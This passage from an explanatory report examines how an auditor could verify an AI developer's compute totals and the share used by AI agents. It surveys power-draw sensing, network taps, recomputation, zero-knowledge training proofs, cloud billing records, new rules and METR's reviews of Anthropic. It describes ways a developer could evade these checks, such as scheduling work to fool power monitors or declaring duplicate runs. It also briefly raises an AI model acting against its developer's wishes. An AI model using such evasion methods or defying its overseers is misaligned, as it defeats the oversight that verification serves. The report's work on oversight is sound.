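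Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which comes closer to what an auditor needs. Several independent organisations jointly keep an append-only registry that links chips to places. Their methods include having members see the machines in person, and each addition needs a majority vote. These visits are expensive and show only what the members saw that day.

Cheating is harder when each of the 2,500 servers signs its own entries than when one central collector signs them all. With a central collector, a dishonest company has to compromise only one server. Otherwise it has to compromise every server that works on the hidden project, and more employees would probably have to take part. I therefore don't think the known attacks make hardware attestation useless in an audit.

 

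### Reliance on the chip maker's keys

Every check so far ends with a certificate from a chip maker. On an Intel TDX server, one Intel program creates the signing key, a second certifies it with a key derived from secrets in the processor, and Intel's certificate service issues a certificate for that second key. The verifier has to trust that Intel certified only genuine processors and kept its own keys secret.

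Hardware attestation can be compromised as early as the factory. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if the manufacturer generates a chip's key outside the chip and copies it in, the key must exist unencrypted in the factory at some point, and anyone who obtains it can forge that chip's statements. If the chip generates its own key pair, the private key never has to leave the chip, but the factory must still prevent anyone from substituting a different public key before the manufacturer certifies it.

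Keys can also leak after the chips are sold. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-based attack that extracted the root secret behind the signing keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. When a maker learns of a leak, it can revoke the affected certificates, but signatures made before the leak look the same as later forgeries. Outside checkpoints limit the damage because a forger cannot add entries to the part of the log the checkpoints already cover.

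The Trusted Computing Group notes that customers gain some protection when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because the two would have to collude to deceive them. This protection is weakening as more cloud providers make their own chips. If an AI developer designed its own accelerators, ran them in its own data centre and reported their use, it would be vouching for its own hardware. A regulator could give the developer's hardware attestations little more weight than its other internal records, unless an outsider had supervised how the factory installed and certified the keys.

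## Can compute use be recorded outside the developer's control?

An outsider who checks a developer's compute has to confirm that the declared uses are true and also look for uses that nobody declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew this distinction for treaties between rival states, which have much less reason to trust each other than a company and its auditor. They divide the work into four checks. For the invented developer, these might be:

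| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Declared uses happened as described | A job declared as a 5,000-chip training run really was that run |
| Declared uses have the required properties | The resulting model passed the required safety tests |
| Declared clusters had no undeclared uses | No secret project ran in the 6.16 million accelerator-hours reported as unused |
| No undeclared clusters exist | The developer has no accelerators beyond the 20,000 it listed |

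A dishonest developer would cheat where it was least likely to be caught, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. The 38.0 million total depends heavily on the last two checks, because a developer could declare only genuine jobs and still run a secret project alongside them.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use about 2.9 million accelerator-hours, nearly 8% of the reported total. An auditor would probably want a smaller margin of error.

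### Measuring the electricity

Hidden work still draws power, and a sensor outside the chip can measure that power without relying on the developer's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's current with a coil sensor. Kimpson fitted a detection model to permitted work only (idling and inference), then tested it on forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

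It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on the invented developer's 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. The test assumed that all training was forbidden, but AI developers train models legitimately every day.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computation an operator could hide by scheduling its work to defeat power measurements. On NVIDIA A100 chips, a schedule that matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. For the invented developer, that would be about 18 million accelerator-hours if the same percentages held. In the worst case, the upper limit on hidden computation was 116% of declared capacity, so the readings ruled out nothing. The limit fell to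 5.9%, or about 2.6 million accelerator-hours, under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the outsider rerun the declared work. Power readings are therefore much more useful when combined with recomputation.

### MIRI's design, step by step

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya bases a whole verification system on recomputation. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, and calls the 2026 paper a working draft. The design assumes two hostile governments that do not trust each other's chips, so it does not depend on hardware attestation. The "verifier" here is the outside party, not a program.

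1. Engineers enclose a group of servers so that data can enter and leave only over monitored links. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators.
2. A network tap on each link copies the passing traffic and hashes it in batches, without interpreting it.
3. The hashes travel over an optical fibre that splits, so the developer and the verifier receive the same ones. The developer recomputes them to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic itself and lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.
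4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must deliver the matching traffic, with the details needed to repeat the computation, to a sealed evaluation room in its own data centre.
5. At least three independent sets of machines check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the work. The developer trusts one set, the verifier another, and a third party the third.
6. If the machines agree, the room releases a result in a format that both sides approved beforehand.

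Suppose a model told an agent on 12 August to submit a job, and the verifier picks that exchange in November. If the developer has since altered its copy, the copy's hash will not match the one the tap recorded. If the developer names the wrong model, rerunning the named one will probably produce different text. The developer committed to the record before it knew what the verifier would pick, and it could not leave the exchange out, because the tap hashed everything on the link.

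The rerun has to match the original exactly. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. The developer therefore has to record the chip type, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the model processed together. Cankaya has reproduced inference exactly for one model with four billion parameters.

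The machines that do the heavy computation do not need to be trustworthy. A small trusted device gives them the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed output, then compares that output with their results. A compromised machine therefore cannot copy the claimed output.

Random checks give good statistical evidence with little effort. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether there are a million records or a trillion. But a record's size on the network is a poor measure of the compute behind it. A training run could occupy 5,000 chips for days and send little data across the boundary, so a random sample of hashes might rarely include any from that run.

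Recomputation can also confirm a result without confirming how much compute produced it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could claim to have run the same work more often than it did. If the hypothetical developer ran an experiment once but declared ten runs, it could use the hours declared for the other nine on a secret project. Recomputing any of the ten would still reproduce the declared result, so the verifier also has to search the declared runs for near-duplicates.

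### What the design requires on site, and what leaves

The verifier has to monitor continuously who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, and whether anyone has moved the taps' cables. Sensors check for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps. Both sides inspect random samples of the optical parts, which are simple enough to check under a microscope. The evaluation room might need only three racks of equipment, but it needs the strictest protection because the verifier's machines handle the developer's secrets there. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

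The traffic never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives hashes and the agreed results, which might just list the hashes that passed. After a violation, the results could identify the suspicious hashes. Cankaya notes that a malicious device could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

A tap at the boundary does not record what happens inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar tap and acknowledges that it does not directly prevent secret work but makes the results harder to get out. A secret experiment whose results stayed in the data centre might therefore escape notice. Tapping the links between servers would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues note that one such link can fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

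Cankaya suggests an optional memory test. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it back within a time limit. A machine secretly holding a model would not have room for all the data. The test would interrupt work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the drives.

### Objections to the design

One reader of the draft posted on the forum LessWrong asked whether the design would forbid training across several data centres, since data sent between sites might also reach unmonitored machines. The reader suggested that it might work if both sites were monitored and the hashes leaving one matched those arriving at the other. Cankaya replied that the volume of data and the difficulty of securing long links make this tricky. Verifiers could randomly sample the optical links, but Cankaya expects that very large single sites will probably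 remove the need to train across sites. By contrast, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that training across many sites will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

Cankaya argues that random checks will deter a government from cheating secretly if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. This works only if people treat a flagged record as evidence of cheating. Readers also objected that AI systems screening the records would flag many innocent ones, and that a cheater could hide among these until the verifier learned to ignore the flags. The draft acknowledges this problem and calls for tests to identify common false alarms. It also calls for an agreed series of investigations that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice, but does not specify that series.

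A reader also argued that exact recomputation would force developers to freeze their software or keep revalidating it. Cankaya answered that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before.

Cankaya agreed with a reader that the system would first need a trusted way to track chips before it could address undeclared data centres, and left chip tracking outside the design. Another reader pointed out that the threat of later punishment might not deter an AI model acting against its developer's wishes. The model's traffic could also pass every hash check, because the record of its actions would be accurate.

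### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. With such proofs, the verifier's own machines would not need to handle the developer's data, and Cankaya would replace the evaluation room with these proofs if they become practical. Existing systems can prove individual runs of a model, though this takes a lot of computation. By Cankaya's figures, ten GPUs could make about 1,100 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.28% of that day's requests broke the rules.

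Training is much harder to prove. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. Their June 2026 design avoids most of this extra computation by checking random parts of the calculation.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the model's architecture, starting weights and dataset. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate values at every step, and outside taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks a step and some of its values at random. The developer reruns that step and produces a proof that the chosen values match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

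A check of 4,605 random values has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of values, but about a 63% chance of missing one that affects one value in 10,000. Some false compute claims are easier to catch. The servers exchange data at every training step, so a tap that counts the exchanges can reveal that a run took more steps than the developer declared.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the training exactly repeatable. They measured that part at 1.6% to 8.2%, but on a seven-billion-parameter model using only eight GPUs. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%, and the proofs about 0.3%. They did not measure a common method that splits each layer across several chips, for which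 existing settings for repeatable training cut communication speed by 64% to 89%.

They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. Thirteen open problems stand in the way:

- Three concern the proofs themselves. The riskiest is to prove backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's weights, in the arithmetic that GPUs really use. Nobody has done this even for a model with a million parameters, and the protocol would need a redesign if it turned out to be impossible.
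- Two concern repeatable arithmetic, including a faster method for the slowest part of the calculation and support for different makes of chip.
- Four concern outside evidence from hardware, such as a tap that is fast enough and a reliable way to match network traffic to the values in the calculation.
- Three would extend the method to models that use only some of their parameters at a time, to reinforcement learning, and to training across several sites, which the paper describes as increasingly common.
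- One is a tool to convert ordinary training code into the description that the proof needs.

One hardware problem is telling cheating apart from silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, the invented developer could expect between 380 and 3,800 events a quarter, each of which might look like tampering.

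Solving every problem would give the auditor proofs about training runs, but the agents' 30% share would still depend on the records of who submitted each job.

### What exists and what is only designed

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Detecting training from a GPU's current | Kimpson tested it with 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Ordinary network taps | On sale; a German stock exchange operator uses 60 devices to capture its network traffic |
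| Taps that two hostile parties can both rely on | Designed, but engineers still have to build and attack-test the full arrangement |
| Exact recomputation of inference | Cankaya has a proof of concept for one small model |
| An evaluation room with three independent sets of machines | Designed only |
| Exactly repeatable training | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured it on eight GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs | Designed only |
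| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | In everyday use |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. An auditor who needs a record this quarter from someone other than the developer will have to rely on those that companies already keep.

### The cloud provider as a second writer

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers keep records for AI regulators, much as banks keep records of their customers' transactions. The legal plan is out of date because it built on US Executive Order 14110, which the government revoked in January 2025, but the paper's account of what providers know is still useful.

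Providers need usage records to bill customers and manage their machines. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably use such data to distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate the computation involved. But a provider without access to the customer's code and data could not confirm what kind of data a model was trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

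Suppose the invented developer rents 4,000 of its 20,000 chips for the whole quarter. The provider's bill should show 4,000 × 2,208 hours, or about 8.8 million accelerator-hours. If the developer's scheduler shows 7.9 million hours of jobs on those chips, the difference may not be an error, because customers usually pay for reserved chips even when they are idle. But if the bill covers 5,000 chips, the developer's inventory is missing 1,000 of them. The auditor should get the bill directly from the provider so the developer can't edit it.

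An allocation record shows which customer had which machines, and when. If the customer runs its own scheduler, the record usually can't show which jobs ran on them, so it can't be used to separate agents' jobs from engineers' jobs.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's computation with the same formula that converts scheduler records into FLOP. It warns that customers could evade limits by spreading work among several providers, and suggests that providers share information. An auditor can also check the developer's payment records for undisclosed providers.

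If someone breaks the rules, a provider's conduct may help show who was responsible. Baker and colleagues reason that a provider should notice a violation on its own machines before an outsider does. A report from the provider would therefore point to the customer, while silence might suggest that the provider was complicit.

### When developer and provider are the same company

Some leading AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them, so that a company could not avoid those duties by calling its compute use internal. This would ensure that somebody keeps the records, but the same executives would control both the cloud division that issues the bill and the research division that pays it.

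A compute provider that is a separate company but a close partner of the developer is only partly independent. A provider that has invested in the developer, or earns much of its revenue from it, has a reason not to contradict the developer's figures. But the provider also has its own accounts and auditor, so a false bill would require more people to cooperate. Whoever audits the developer's records should find out who owns shares in whom, and whether anyone at the developer can edit the provider's usage records.

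Even when a developer owns all its chips and data centres, its suppliers may keep useful records. Chip sellers' invoices could help confirm that the developer bought 20,000 accelerators, though not that it listed every cluster. The electricity company's meter could show that a site was busy throughout the quarter.

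## What do current rules and outside assessments require of these records?

A developer can refuse to show an auditor its scheduler records or cloud bills unless a law or an agreement obliges it to. Two recent sets of rules are relevant: a voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House, and the logging duty in the EU AI Act. Neither appears to require an audit of compute totals or agent usage records. METR has seen more of this data than either would guarantee, but only because Anthropic chose to give it access.

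### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the government released on 29 September 2026. According to Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, each developer is to monitor for risks, set up its own controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators test those controls (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Internal teams are to address any risks identified, and an independent board committee is to oversee the response.

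The accord gave no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Assign some of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
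| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and review compliance |

These commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards needed to test the controls, but could do walkthroughs in the meantime. A control that starts on 31 January leaves the first 30 days of the quarter unprotected, so April to June would be the first fully covered quarter.

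"Technical safety controls" need not include IT general controls. A developer could list the filters that block dangerous requests and the limits on what its agents may do, and an auditor could find them all effective without opening the scheduler's database. Neither Desai's summary nor the December commitments mention compute totals or agent usage records, though a developer could still ask its new auditor to examine them.

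### The auditors' objections

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A developer might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is reviewing, or agree on a scope so narrow that a favourable report leaves out the main risks. At the invented developer, for instance, a report could cover 18,000 of the 20,000 chips, and a reader who missed that detail would think it covered the whole company.

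Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. They would also need enough evidence and the freedom to report bad news. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN likewise wants rules for auditors. The article also argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do the work badly.

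Both firms sell audits, and Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assurance that Desai recommends, so stricter entry rules could bring them business. The gap is still real, because the accord apparently lets a developer hire someone who follows no standard like ISAE 3000. Such standards already contain most of what Desai wants, including criteria that readers can see.

Rules written by accountants could also exclude the people who understand AI best, such as those at METR, which is a research nonprofit rather than an audit firm. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background is automatically enough. The AICPA (the US accountants' professional body) and AIUC (which has a certification scheme for AI agents) have tried to combine the two. Their joint service pairs an accountant's examination of a company's controls with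 quarterly technical tests of its agents.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to auditing a statement such as "our models are unlikely to escape human control". It is a much weaker objection to auditing a compute total, since an accelerator-hour is easy to define and an auditor can recalculate the sum. The agents' share falls in between because its value depends heavily on how it is defined.

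### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems for choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The logs must help people identify when the system might pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor how it operates in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

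Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an auditor who arrived in November could still read July's entries. Article 12 does not mention hashes, outside checkpoints or second writers, so a provider could comply with an ordinary log that its administrators can edit. The draft ISO standard on AI logging may supply some of the missing detail.

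EU lawmakers have postponed this duty. For the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, it will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, it will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Even then, Article 12 will not by itself cover the invented developer's report, for several reasons:

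- An agent that writes code and launches experiments is not normally a high-risk system. It could become one if the developer also used it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating employees' performance.
- The Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system before the system goes on sale or into service. A company might put an agent into service simply by using it for its own work, so this exemption may not cover every internal agent, but the agent would still have to be high-risk for Article 12 to apply.
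- The article concerns events in one system. It does not require anyone to add up accelerator-hours across a company or to work out how many of them went to agents' jobs.

Another part of the Act does depend on a compute figure. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or they learn that it will. At 40% of peak speed, the invented developer's run on 5,000 chips for 20 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a model that needed three such runs would just pass the threshold. If a database fault lost the record of one of those runs, the developer might wrongly conclude that it did not have to notify the Commission. The Commission can ask for the documentation, but the Act does not require an outside auditor to test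 the figure first. The threshold also does not show how much compute the company's experiments or internal agents used.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has voluntarily gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of that information, including details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. In its proposal for measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics such as AI's share of research and the allocation of compute. The invented developer reports these kinds of figures.

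METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over those eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes measures of two main stages of training, the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

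Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively put AI's contribution at about 80%.

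The finding about compute depends on Anthropic's compute records being complete. If a developer doubled its training compute but left a new cluster out of the data it gave an evaluator, its models would improve faster while its recorded compute grew at the old rate. The evaluator might then credit AI assistance with progress that came from more chips. There is no sign that this happened at Anthropic, but to rule it out, METR would have had to check the data against something other than the list it was given.

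METR seems to have accepted the extracts it received from Anthropic without testing them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR worked from records and interviews, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though the access was better than METR had expected. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Neither describes METR testing who could edit a database, rerunning a query, or tracing a total back to individual jobs. Accepting the extracts is reasonable for a research team estimating a trend with wide margins of error, but an auditor attesting to a compute total would need to test them.

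METR once planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, which would have been closer to checking a compute report. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's own estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in July. METR has not published a check of that estimate.

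### Redactions and independence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A table in the report describes what METR could not discuss, which Bot Mutiny lists as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

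METR had read the redacted evidence, so the redactions do not weaken its own reasons for its conclusions. But readers cannot test those reasons, and METR wrote that they have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR did not get far enough with the dropped check to form a judgement.

METR's independence matters more because readers cannot see the evidence. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions, a pressure that would affect any evaluator in its position. A legal right of access would largely remove that pressure, but the accord does not appear to provide one.

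### What METR found in Anthropic's own reports

METR has also reviewed, with varying levels of access, several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a review from October 2026, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Reviewers with only the report to work from can find gaps in its argument but can't detect a false number that is consistent with the rest of the report.

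An earlier review, METR (2026), found a small counting error in Anthropic's February 2026 report. In summarising a survey of how staff used its models, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report after the review. It also criticised the survey's small sample, its question framing and the lack of detail in its answer options. METR still agreed that the risk in question was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report.

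Blank fields in job records can make the reported share of computing used by agents too low. Suppose 1.9 million of the invented developer's accelerator-hours come from jobs where the field that marks an agent's work is blank, and the query counts all of them as engineers' jobs. The developer would report that agents' jobs used 30% of its accelerator-hours, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 35%. An auditor should therefore ask how many blanks there are and how the query treats them.

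METR's review of the August 2026 report questioned Anthropic's public description of the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

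The public sentence was true of the 1.97 figure, so recalculating that figure would not have revealed a problem. METR could see the difference in emphasis because it had both versions. An auditor of a compute report should likewise ask for the drafts and internal estimates behind the published wording, as well as the query that produced the total.

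## What can an auditor conclude when some of the safeguards are missing?

Few developers will have every safeguard working in the first quarter they report on. An auditor who arrives in November may find that administrators could edit July's records without being detected, or that nobody kept a log for part of the quarter. The auditor must then decide whether the remaining evidence supports the figures of 38.0 million accelerator-hours and a 30% share for agents.

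### Are the safeguards preconditions?

On a strict view, nobody can rely on a figure if someone could have changed the data or the program behind it without leaving a trace. BDO supports part of this argument, noting that conclusions based on an inaccurate or incomplete system-generated report may be invalid even if the auditor designed the tests well. For example, an auditor might trace 200 jobs from a list without finding an error, even though an administrator had already removed a whole project from it.

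This shows that the auditor needs a reliable list, but good controls are not the only way to get one. Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB standard for work outside financial audits, an auditor giving reasonable assurance must test controls when relying on them to work or when other tests cannot provide enough evidence by themselves. AUASB likewise tells financial auditors to look at IT controls where direct tests are not enough. If a small developer with poor controls ran 40 jobs on rented chips, an auditor could still check its total by comparing every job with outside records. The invented developer ran 5 million jobs, mostly on its own chips, so its auditor will usually need to rely on controls as well.

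### Compensating controls and direct tests

When one control fails, another may have served the same purpose. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008) explains how to judge such failures in financial reporting. A failed control is a material weakness only if there is a reasonable possibility that the failure defeats the control's purpose, that a program or report becomes unreliable as a result, and that a material error then goes undetected. Under the guide, the burden of proof is on whoever argues that the failure is harmless.

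In one of its examples, a company fails to limit who has administrator rights over its financial databases, but a separate control monitors access to the general ledger. The monitoring may be enough to protect the ledger, but not the inventory records if it doesn't cover them. At the invented developer, a monitor that reported every edit to the job records could make up for having too many administrators, but only if it also covered the table that identifies agents' accounts and the auditor tested that it worked.

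Two controls give less protection if the same cause can defeat both. For example, monitoring administrators adds little if they can switch the monitoring off. The Institute of Internal Auditors calculates that if two unrelated failures each have a 10% chance of causing a $1 million error, the chance of a $2 million error is 1%. If the failures are related, the chance could be much higher.

Without a compensating control, the auditor can test the records directly. BDO suggests independent reconciliations, further corroboration and larger samples. ISAE 3000 also allows this, because being unable to do one test does not limit the auditor's conclusion if another provides enough evidence.

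Direct testing fails when no independent record survives. A larger sample doesn't help. If an administrator has edited the database, an auditor who checks all 5 million entries in the report against it will find perfect agreement. Some facts also leave few traces outside the developer. An electricity meter may show that the chips were busy in July, but not whether an agent or an engineer submitted the jobs. If the scheduler never recorded which one did, and the developer deleted its agents' logs in October, the auditor probably cannot find out.

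### Could a tamper-evident log replace the controls?

A tamper-evident log can replace some tests of access. If a regulator has received a checkpoint every hour since 1 July, the auditor can detect later edits to old entries and doesn't need to know everyone who could have made them. The auditor still has to find out who could change a record before it entered the log, or change the query that totals the records.

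The log also needs controls, starting with access to its signing key. Suppose an engineer leaves with a copy of the key and the log. The engineer could add invented jobs, sign a new checkpoint and send it to the witness, which would accept it because it extends the previous one. The real logging program's next checkpoint would then conflict with the false one, and the witness would refuse the real one. This would reveal a problem, but the auditor could not tell from the hashes which version was genuine and would need to know who had access to the key. Keeping the key inside a security chip makes it harder to copy, but anyone who controls the server may still be able to have the chip sign false entries.

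The logging software needs change control because a new version could skip one project and still sign everything else correctly. Even with hardware attestation, someone has to review each version. Cryptography therefore reduces the number of people and programs the auditor has to examine, but does not remove the need for IT general controls.

A tamper-evident log adds most against senior managers, because ordinary controls are weakest against them. The IT Governance Institute warns that people can get around controls by colluding and that managers can override them. According to KPMG, management can bypass some IT controls when a company struggles to separate duties. The model reports in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) warn that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, partly because fraud can involve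 collusion or overriding controls.

An executive could order one employee to delete a project's July jobs and another to approve the deletion, but could not make the regulator give back a checkpoint it already holds. With outside checkpoints, managers can no longer wait until October, see the quarter's total and then decide to lower it. They have to hide jobs as they happen, before they know the total, and probably with help from the people running those jobs. The checkpoints don't stop managers from leaving a project out from the start.

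Auditors also ask managers to state in writing that they have provided all the relevant information they know of. Such a statement cannot prove that no other cluster exists. But if the auditor doubts the signers' honesty, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to reconsider how far to trust their other statements and the evidence in general.

### The kinds of conclusion

An auditor giving limited assurance reports that "nothing has come to our attention", while one giving reasonable assurance states a direct opinion. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) compares reasonable assurance to an audit of a company's accounts and limited assurance to a review of them. For limited assurance, the auditor may rely more on questioning staff and comparing totals, and less on testing controls or getting outside evidence. The result must still meaningfully increase readers' confidence.

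The auditor can give separate conclusions at different levels, such as reasonable assurance on the total and limited assurance on the agents' share. But under ISAE 3000, a lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance. Otherwise, a developer that had lost its July records could ask for a weaker check.

At either level, the conclusion is unmodified if the auditor has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. If not, the auditor chooses among three modified conclusions:

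| Problem | The effect is material but not pervasive | The effect is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The figure is wrong | Qualified: the figure is acceptable "except for" a stated error | Adverse: the figure does not follow the criteria |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified: the figure is acceptable "except for" the possible effects of a stated gap | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion |

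An effect is pervasive if it is not limited to particular parts of the report, if it involves or could involve a substantial proportion of the report, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the report. ISAE 3000 sets no percentage, so auditors must use their judgement. When evidence is missing, they may also withdraw from the engagement if the law allows it.

According to IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability reports on periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Its model reports use the same four kinds of conclusion. A compute total would not normally count as sustainability information, so ISAE 3000 would still apply. IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) describes a staff study of other subjects that auditors examine under ISAE 3000, with a final report due for discussion in December.

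In August 2026 the board also proposed changes to three standards for financial audits. According to IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), these would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is reliable and broaden tests of controls. The consultation runs until 15 December. The changes could influence how auditors test a compute figure, but they concern evidence rather than the kinds of conclusion an auditor can reach.

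The five cases below apply these rules to the invented developer, with one safeguard failing at a time. An error counts as material here if it reaches 5% of the total (1.9 million accelerator-hours) or two percentage points in the agents' share. Other auditors might make some of these judgments differently.

### Administrators could edit the database unseen

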